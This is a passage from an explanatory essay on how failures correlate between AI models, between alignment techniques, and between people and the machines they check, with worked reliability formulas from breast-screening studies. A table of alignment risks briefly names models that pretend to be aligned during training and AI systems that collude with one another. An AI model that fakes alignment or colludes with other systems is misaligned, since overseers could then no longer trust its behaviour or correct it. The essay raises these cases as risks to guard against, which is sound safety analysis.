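A study of programming found the opposite. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from the stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, although repeated attempts by the same model still failed alike. The two results may differ because a multiple-choice question offers a few tempting wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. It is therefore unsafe to assume that stronger models' failures always overlap more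 or always overlap less.

Larger panels do not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

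Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine of them were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent for a simulated panel with independent votes. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

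A test of legal knowledge produced a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it, because models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Anyone who wanted to use only the best model would first need to identify it using questions with known answers.

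Correlations between pairs of models can also lead to underestimates of how often all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, across 67 models, estimates from pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions. On multiple-choice tests, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. Anyone who plans to rely on several models therefore needs to test them on tasks like those they will be used for, and count the cases where all of them fail.

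### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

AI companies also combine several techniques for making a model safe, in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much this depends on whether the techniques fail independently. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

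Dung and Mai examined seven techniques. In training with human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and in training with AI feedback, another model rates them using written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system is then trained on the combined work. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

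They then asked which of these techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
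| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

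Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three easiest techniques to adopt, but they share nearly all of their weaknesses because they modify the same basic training process. Combining them therefore adds less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend research into combining these two, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

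The two researchers based their analysis on their own judgement and took no measurements. They also mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary but describe it as exposed to both in their discussion. Two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail together, because each condition creates only a chance of failure. The table is most useful for identifying which combinations to test first.

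### Whether people and AI make different mistakes

Having a person check an AI makes most sense if people and AI find different cases hard. There is some evidence that people's errors are more varied than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three leading models on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, while citing a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the panel of nine models.

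Both analyses compared people with other people and models with other models, so neither measured whether a person and a model fail on the same cases. Kohli's figure for people is also less direct than the figure for models, because it comes from ten labels drawn at random from a large pool for each item rather than from tracking the same people across items. The results support using several people to check one another, but only indirectly support using a person to check an AI.

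Other evidence suggests that people's and machines' mistakes do overlap. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data began to make mistakes more like people's. In Kohli's experiment, the models disagreed more on sentences that also divided human readers, although the relationship was weak. The two missile-interceptor experiments gave the same task to students in the 1980s and AI agents in 2026. Both groups went wrong mainly on geometry, and both had trouble comparing angles when the computer rounded its numbers. Their exact mistakes often differed, though, and the comparison is rough because no one ran the two sets of programs on the same test cases.

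This evidence does not support a standard figure for the correlation between human and AI errors. The correlation probably varies by task, and is likely to be higher when the case itself is difficult, such as a blurred scan or an ambiguous instruction, than when the difficulty comes from fatigue or gaps in a model's training. An organisation can estimate it by having people and the AI judge the same cases separately and counting the ones both get wrong. This test does not measure the dependence that arises when the person sees the AI's answer first.

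### How designers seek diversity

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways in which several components could fail together and changing the design to remove them. Some designers of critical software have used two different programs to detect faults. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. Swedish railway engineers designed signals to turn red if two programs disagreed. Both systems can detect a fault without identifying which program is right, but only if the programs disagree when one is wrong.

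The simplest way to seek diversity in AI systems is to use different models. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the model mattered most, changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Even so, a vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

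Models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common models and test against the same benchmarks. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly.

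The share of problems that a pair misses depends on how often each member errs and how much their errors overlap. Suppose a person misses 20 percent of problems and must choose an AI to help. An AI that misses 30 percent, and whose misses have a 0.3 correlation with the person's, would leave 11.5 percent undetected. One that misses 50 percent but fails independently would leave 10 percent, so the less accurate AI would be the better partner. If it missed 60 percent, the pair would miss 12 percent, and the more accurate AI would be better. Designers therefore have to measure error rates and overlap on the same cases.

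A different kind of check may add more protection than another model. A program that tests whether code runs, or a second sensor that measures temperature where the first measures pressure, does not depend on the training data that models share. But a test written from a mistaken specification will still pass a program that follows that specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a group of models, however large, also judges work against a specification it did not write.

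Designers can also find shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and designers can detect it without knowing the right answer. But if both models accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, their agreement looks the same as when both are correct.

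None of these measurements used cases chosen to defeat the system, whereas an attacker looks for cases where every check fails.

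## A reliability model of a person working with a machine

Seeing a machine's output can affect a person's decision. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a way to include this effect in a reliability calculation. The method was developed for readers, the specialists who examine breast X-rays for signs of cancer.

The readers used a tool that analysed a digital copy of each X-ray and marked features worth examining. The tool did not diagnose, and the reader alone decided whether to recall the patient for more tests. Strigini and colleagues modelled only misses, in which a reader fails to recall a patient who has cancer, so the miss rates in their model are proportions of cancer cases. The same equations apply to false alarms.

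### When the person and the tool search separately

The tool's designers intended readers to examine each X-ray alone, then look at the marks and reconsider. The first model that Strigini and colleagues examined, "parallel detection", follows this procedure. It divides the work into two steps. Either the reader or the tool can detect a suspicious feature, but only the reader can judge whether it is likely to be cancer. The system therefore misses a cancer if both overlook it, or if at least one of them finds it but the reader judges it harmless. If these failures are independent:

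Share missed = m × h + c × (1 − m × h)

Here m is the share of cancers the tool fails to mark, h is the share the reader overlooks, and c is the share of found cancers that the reader then misjudges. Suppose m is 10 percent, h is 20 percent and c is 10 percent. Then 2 percent of cancers escape both the reader and the tool, and the reader misjudges a tenth of the rest, so the system misses 11.8 percent. Without the tool, the reader would miss 28 percent.

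Strigini and colleagues nevertheless found the model unsuitable. Readers might search or judge differently when they have the tool, so data on readers working alone might give the wrong values. Some X-rays are hard for both the reader and the tool, so the two are unlikely to fail independently. Readers may not detect and judge in separate steps, which would make h and c impossible to measure. They may also judge a feature differently if the tool found it. Nothing forced readers to examine the X-ray before looking at the marks.

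A British trial later showed how misleading the parallel model could be. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed its results for 50 readers, who judged the same cases with and without the tool. They missed 24.7 percent of cancers without it and 24.2 percent with it. They would have missed only 14.3 percent with the tool if they had recalled every cancer they caught alone and every cancer it marked correctly. The parallel model allows for readers misjudging marked cancers, which could explain some of the gap. But observers also saw readers treat the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient, which the model rules out.

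Researchers still use the parallel model for AI. Radpour's laboratory calculation is a version of it without the judging step. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that researchers studying people and AI commonly assume independent errors. It describes the assumption as most plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are few and scattered.

### A formula that includes the machine's effect

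The replacement model follows the X-ray from the tool to the reader. The machine is right if it marks the cancer and wrong if it does not. These two possibilities cover every cancer, so:

P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(person fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Strigini and colleagues call this the "sequential" model. It does not assume that the person and the machine fail independently, or that the person follows a particular procedure. The two conditional probabilities reflect the effect of the machine's marks on the reader, whether the reader trusts them, ignores them or finds them distracting. If the two are equal, the reader is on average as likely to fail when the machine is right as when it is wrong.

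Some cancers are harder to find than others, so Strigini and colleagues applied the formula to each class of cases and added up the results:

Share missed = Σ p(x) × [r(x) × (1 − m(x)) + w(x) × m(x)]

Σ is the sum over all classes. For each class x, p(x) is its share of all cancers and m(x) is the machine's miss rate. The person's miss rate is r(x) when the machine is right and w(x) when it is wrong. Cases in the same class should be about equally hard for the person and about equally hard for the machine.

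In principle, every case could be its own class. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) estimates how likely doctors are to err on a single case by having several doctors grade it and counting the wrong grades. The algorithm's chance of error on that case is harder to estimate, because a neural network's output score is often a poor guide to how likely the network is to be right. For most purposes, analysts have to use a few broad classes instead.

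### A worked example

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the formula with two classes. They chose the numbers to be realistic in size but did not take them from a real tool.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Person misses when the machine is right | 14% | 40% |
| Person misses when the machine is wrong | 18% | 90% |

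The reader misses about 14.3 percent of easy cases (0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07) and 60.5 percent of difficult cases (0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41). Weighting these rates by 90 and 10 percent gives a miss rate of 18.9 percent for the combined system.

Suppose the designers can make the machine ten times better on one class of cases. Easy cases may seem the obvious choice because they are nine times as common.

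| Machine | Cancers the machine fails to mark | Cancers the combined system misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Ten times better on easy cases | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Ten times better on difficult cases | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 0% | 16.6% |

If the designers tested the machine alone, they would choose to improve it on easy cases, because this would prevent about 57 machine misses per 1,000 cancers, compared with about 37 for difficult cases. But the combined system would catch only 2 more cancers per 1,000 if the machine improved on easy cases, and 18 more if it improved on difficult ones. According to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Computer Aided Detection*, Robert Sorkin and David Woods had already shown in 1985 that tuning a computer as if it worked alone does not always produce the best combination of computer and person.

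The machine leaves fewer cancers unmarked than the combined system misses, but that is not a reason to remove the reader. Such tools catch most cancers partly by marking many harmless features. In the British trial, the tool marked at least one feature in about 82 percent of healthy cases. A clinic that recalled everyone with a mark would recall most of the healthy women it screened.

### The influence term and the floor

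The two improvements have such different effects because the reader depends on the machine much more for difficult cases. Strigini and colleagues measure this with an influence term, t(x), which is the person's miss rate when the machine is wrong minus the rate when it is right:

t(x) = w(x) − r(x)

In the example, t(x) is 4 percentage points for easy cases and 50 for difficult ones. The share missed within a class can then be written more simply:

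Share missed in class x = r(x) + m(x) × t(x)

Cutting the machine's miss rate for a class of cases by one percentage point therefore cuts the system's miss rate for that class by t(x)/100 of a point, where t(x) is in percentage points. The reduction is 0.04 of a point for easy cases and 0.5 for difficult ones. Designers gain most by improving the machine on classes that are common, that it often gets wrong, and in which its errors strongly affect the person.

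The first term, r(x), is the lowest miss rate the system can reach by improving the machine alone. Even with a perfect machine, the reader would miss 14 percent of easy cancers and 40 percent of difficult ones, or 16.6 percent overall. To go lower, the clinic has to change how the reader performs. If training reduced the reader's miss rate on easy cases by 4 percentage points, whether or not the machine was right, the system's miss rate would fall from 18.9 to 15.3 percent. In this example, modest training would therefore reduce misses more than a perfect machine would.

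Averages can hide these effects. In the field, the machine misses 10.4 percent of cancers and its average influence is 8.6 points. Multiplying these averages and adding the floor gives a predicted miss rate of 17.5 percent for the system, but the actual rate is 18.9 percent. The difference is the covariance between m(x) and t(x), which is positive here because the machine fails most often on the cases where its failures do the most harm.

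A change that improves a machine's average performance can make the system worse. Suppose the designers retune the example's machine so that its miss rate falls from 7 to 2 percent on easy cases but rises from 41 to 60 percent on difficult ones. The machine's overall miss rate falls from 10.4 to 7.8 percent, but the system's rises from 18.9 to 19.7 percent. The system misses slightly fewer easy cancers, but its miss rate for difficult ones rises from 60.5 to 70 percent. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, warn that a tool can shift risk from some patients to others in this way even when its overall effect is good. The average patient might benefit while patients of a certain age or ethnic group face more risk.

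### Separating influence from difficulty

t(x) can be large even when the machine's errors do not cause the person's errors. Suppose a class contains 50 clear cancers and 50 faint ones. The machine misses 10 percent of the clear cancers and 70 percent of the faint ones. The reader ignores the machine and misses 10 percent of the clear cancers and 80 percent of the faint ones. The reader then misses about 28 percent of cancers when the machine is right and 71 percent when it is wrong, so t(x) is about 44 percentage points. Strigini and colleagues suggest that "coherence index" may be a better name for t(x), because it measures only how closely the person's success follows the machine's.

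One way to separate the two is to record how the same people judge the same cases without the machine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) include this in a more general model in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* For each case, they record whether the person's unaided judgement, the machine's output and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. They count these patterns in seven clinical studies, including one in which 21 specialists diagnosed bowel growths from 504 video clips, first alone and then with an AI.

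*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar data for a large language model that accepts audio. The model analysed recordings of patients' voices and proposed one of seven categories, such as a benign growth or possible cancer. The researchers asked 32 clinicians to choose a category for each of 25 patients, and to reconsider one to two weeks later with the model's answer.

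The table compares these two studies with the British breast-screening trial. It counts only missed cancers for breast X-rays and all errors for the other tasks.

| Task | Person wrong when machine right: alone | With machine | Person wrong when machine wrong: alone | With machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays | 14.0% | 12.4% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Bowel videos | 14.0% | 5.5% | 47.9% | 58.2% |
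| Voice recordings | 44.8% | 30.0% | 61.4% | 70.1% |

With the breast-screening tool, t is 47 points. Even without the tool, the readers missed far more of the cancers it got wrong than of those it got right, a gap of 43 points. Most of the apparent influence therefore came from cancers that were hard for both the readers and the tool. In the bowel study, the gap grew from 34 to 53 points when the specialists saw the AI's output, and in the voice study it grew from 17 to 40. The machine seems to have had more influence in these two studies, perhaps because it proposed an answer instead of marking places to look.

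Some of the change in the voice study could have come from the second look. But Hou and colleagues found that clinicians abandoned 5.1 percent of their correct answers when the model agreed with them and 23.5 percent when it proposed a wrong one, a difference that is hard to explain by a second look alone. With the model's help, the clinicians were wrong in 43 percent of assessments. They would still be wrong in 30 percent if the model were always right and they reacted to its correct answers as before.

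### From the trial to the field

Fewer than 1 percent of screened women have cancer, so a trial with a realistic mix of patients would have to be very large to include enough cancers. Trial organisers instead include a much higher proportion of cancers, and may also include a different mix of easy and difficult ones. In the example, difficult cases make up 20 percent of cancers in the trial but 10 percent in the field. The combined system misses 23.5 percent of cancers in the trial and 18.9 percent in the field, even though the reader and the machine each perform the same in both settings on easy cases and on difficult ones.

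An analyst cannot make this correction if a trial reports only an overall miss rate. With separate rates for each class, the analyst can replace the trial's mix of cases with the clinic's. The same approach can allow for a new version of the tool or for less experienced readers. But it works only if the classes capture most of what makes a case difficult. If the clinic's "difficult" cases are fainter than the trial's, the trial's rates will be wrong for them.

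The move from trial to clinic may also change the rates themselves. Readers in the British trial saw a cancer in one of every three cases, and readers may behave differently when cancers are rare. Alberdi and colleagues add that readers in everyday practice may have earlier X-rays and medical records to consult, and more time to learn how the tool behaves. The formula cannot predict how much these differences matter, but it gives the change in the result for any assumed change in the reader's miss rates.

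### Where to draw the boundary

Strigini and colleagues drew the system's boundary around one reader and one tool, with the recall decision as the output. The reader makes that decision, so the system fails whenever the reader does, while a failure of the tool is a component failure. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) draws the same boundary for other alerting tools, such as collision alarms in cars.

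British breast screening often uses two readers, so it may be more appropriate to model both readers and the tool as one system. Suppose two readers like the one in the example use the same tool, and the clinic recalls a patient if either reader recommends it. Multiplying 18.9 percent by itself gives a 3.6 percent chance that both readers miss a cancer. But both readers see the same difficult X-rays, and the tool leaves out the same marks for both. If they otherwise fail independently, applying the formula separately to each class and each machine result gives 6.1 percent. An analyst who studied only one reader and the tool would not find this shared failure. The real figure would also depend on how the clinic settles disagreements, which British readers often do in a group discussion.

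The system's boundary also affects what counts as a failure. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues report that in about 13.5 percent of the recalls of cancer patients in the British trial, the reader recalled the woman because of a harmless feature in the X-ray rather than the cancer. Such a recall is a success if the system's output is the recall decision. If the system also includes the follow-up tests, the recall is a success only if those tests find the cancer, and they may miss it if doctors examine only the feature the reader reported.

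*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, specifies the operating conditions and documents the evidence. In the example, a valid claim would be that one reader using this tool fails to recall 18.9 percent of patients with cancer, given the mix of easy and difficult cases in the field.

### When a new machine changes the person

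The model's main limit is that changing the machine may also change how the person performs. The table of possible improvements assumes that the reader's miss rates stay the same when the machine improves. But readers who notice the improvement might examine X-rays less carefully, which would raise those rates. Strigini and colleagues acknowledge that some critics may consider the model useless for this reason and want to rely only on large trials in realistic conditions.

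They reply that such trials may be impossible, and that a model lets analysts use whatever evidence exists about how people react to machines. They consider the model's predictions a good guide only for small changes. They also doubt that readers would notice if the tool missed fewer cancers, since cancers are rare in screening and the tool misses few of them.

That last point is weaker than the rest of the reply. Readers might not notice fewer misses, but the vendor may tell them the new version is better. They would also notice more false marks, which often accompany a more sensitive tool. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe how extra false marks can take up readers' time and attention, or lead them to dismiss correct marks too. A more sensitive tool could therefore make readers miss more cancers even if they do not trust it.

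The formula can show how large such a reaction would have to be to matter. Making the example's machine ten times better on difficult cases lowers the system's miss rate by 1.8 percentage points. If readers then missed an extra 2 percent of the cancers that the machine marked correctly, the whole gain would disappear. A designer who expects a reaction of about that size would know to test readers with the new version before introducing it. The model is therefore useful for deciding what to test, though it can't replace testing.

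Campagner and colleagues suspect that highly accurate AI can discourage people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". In four of their seven studies, the AI was more accurate than clinicians working alone. In all four, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. But a more accurate AI is right in more disagreements, so the same pattern could appear even if clinicians were no less willing to correct it. The studies also covered different tasks, so they do not show how people react when one AI improves.

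People also differ in how a tool affects them, so a single t(x) for a class can average over opposite effects. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) used regression on data from the British trial to estimate the tool's effect on different readers and cases. According to Gadala and colleagues' summary, the tool helped less able readers more, mostly with easier cancers, but made only the more able readers worse on difficult cancers.

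Gadala and colleagues then tested whether designers could use such differences to choose better settings. They asked 47 people to correct texts using a simulated spell-checker, and varied how readily it flagged a word. The best setting depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier texts, a more sensitive setting reduced the errors of more able users by 30 percent. But participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so letting users choose may not produce the best combination of person and machine.

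## How people behave when they check a machine's work

The third premise in the case for combined systems is that people still judge independently when they check a machine's work. The reliability formula for breast screening can represent readers who do not, but it does not explain why. Psychologists distinguish three tendencies that make people worse at checking, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

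### Automation bias, complacency and fading attention

Automation bias affects the judgement itself, because the person relies on the machine's output, or lack of output, to decide the case. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Professional pilots have made both types of error in flight simulators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports error rates of around 55 percent in scenarios where the information needed to catch the machine's mistake was available.

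Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine that usually works. A complacent person's attention is elsewhere, so they do not weigh the machine's answer at all. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to having several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

Attention also declines over time, whether or not the person trusts the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cited vigilance research going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

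A radiologist working with software could miss the same tumour in three ways. After an hour of healthy scans, the radiologist might look at the next one without taking it in. The radiologist might be on the phone while the software sorts the scans. Or the radiologist might look straight at the tumour and dismiss it because the software has not marked it. A break would help in the first case and fewer competing tasks in the second, but neither would help much in the third.

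### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also expect the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has spent months watching a machine run a plant may control it as clumsily as a beginner. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

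Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are good. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer who must click a button to approve each AI output can click it without taking in what the output says.

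Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft, which keep running while the operator works out what is wrong. A radiologist can start afresh with each scan, so catching up on what has already happened is less of a problem. Fading skills and the difficulty of checking a machine that may be better than its checker are just as much a problem with AI.

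### Breast X-rays that the tool got wrong

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when a tool that marks suspicious areas fails to mark a cancer. The study used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, chosen so that the tool failed on an unusually large share. The tool missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong areas in 11 cases and nothing in the other 9.

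Twenty readers who had taken part in the earlier British trial judged the cases with the tool's output. They caught so few cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

| Cancers | Caught with the tool's output | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |
| 10 that the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
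| 11 that it marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 that it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The cases were hard. Experienced readers re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were, and their answers suggested that six were probably invisible on the X-rays. Even with those six left out, readers with the tool caught fewer cancers than readers without it, 61 percent compared with 73 percent. Among the remaining cancers that the tool had not marked, they caught 33 percent compared with 54 percent.

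The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they did not assign readers at random, and the groups may have differed in ways other than use of the tool. Readers with the tool caught somewhat fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped, and recalled somewhat fewer healthy women. Neither overall difference was statistically significant, but both are consistent with those readers being more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance would matter most in borderline cases, so it could explain part of the larger gap for unmarked cancers, though probably not all of it.

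The readers' behaviour may also have been reasonable given their experience. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had contained only one or two unmarked cancers but 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so a reader could have learned that unmarked cases were usually healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

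Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers had searched unmarked X-rays less carefully or had seen the cancers and decided they were harmless. Searching less carefully would be closer to complacency, while dismissing a cancer they had seen would be closer to automation bias in its narrower sense. Making readers look for longer would help only if they had searched less carefully.

In the original trial, the tool's effect depended on the reader's ability. Povyakalo and colleagues estimated that the 44 less able readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers when they used it, while the 6 most able readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). These effects roughly cancelled out in the trial's average.

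The estimate for the strongest readers is uncertain because there were only six and the researchers chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. Readers chosen for doing well without the tool might also do worse in another session by chance. The researchers thought this was unlikely to have mattered much, because they had ranked readers by a score that also counted false alarms and was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers readers caught.

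### Experiments with current AI

Language models give reasons and cite sources, which might help people recognise a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

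The AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times.

Nearly all of those 17 cases involved a citation that seemed convincing. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Apparent support also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34 to 76.9 percent. The physicians were therefore using a usually reliable clue rather than deferring blindly. The readers in the breast-screening study may have used missing marks in a similar way.

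The experiment does not establish that the citations caused the changes, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. The case numbers are also small.

Experience partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. This is compatible with the finding that the breast-screening tool hindered the strongest readers,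 because they had more correct judgements on difficult cancers to lose.

Some trials have found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after using an AI in 0.6 percent of observations, and adopted a wrong AI output in a way that caused harm in 0.2 percent. These are percentages of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Chanda's physicians dropped 17 right answers to follow wrong advice, which is 2.3 percent of all their decisions but 35 percent of the cases where this could have happened. The low figures for lung pathology could mean that the pathologists resisted wrong advice or that they rarely received any.

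*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice. Some physicians received material prepared by a chatbot and others did not, and a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups' notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes could be similar overall and still contain a few important mistakes. People can also give a machine's output too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants underused AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information.

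### Why attention costs more as AI improves

Inattention can be a rational response to a machine that is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon built an economic model of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a more general version, in which the AI makes a mistake with probability p and a reviewer chooses how much effort to put into finding it. The employer cannot observe this effort and pays according to whether the final answers are correct.

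Suppose a careful check always catches a mistake but takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. Each mistake that gets through costs the employer $5,000, and the employer pays the reviewer a bonus for each case that ends up correct. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so it raises the reviewer's expected bonus by p times the bonus. The reviewer therefore gains by checking only if the bonus exceeds $1 ÷ p.

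| AI error rate | Minimum bonus per correct case | Average harm prevented per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $500 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 |

In every row, $1 of effort prevents more than $1 of harm. But the employer can buy that effort for less than the harm it prevents only in the first row. At an error rate of 1 percent, the employer would do better to let the mistakes through.

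Checking only a random sample of the reviewer's work does not stop the required payment from growing as the machine's mistakes become rarer. If the employer examines and rewards one case in ten, the bonus must be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues proved that the payment grows without limit under any rule that depends only on accuracy, although a more complicated rule may make it grow more slowly than 1/p, where p is the machine's error rate.

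The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that pay cannot fall below zero. In the example, at a 1 percent error rate, fining a reviewer $100 for every wrong answer would create the same incentive as paying a $100 bonus for every right one. Few people would accept such a contract, though professional liability works somewhat like it. Many reviewers also care about the patients or customers affected. Knowledge at Wharton argues in its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

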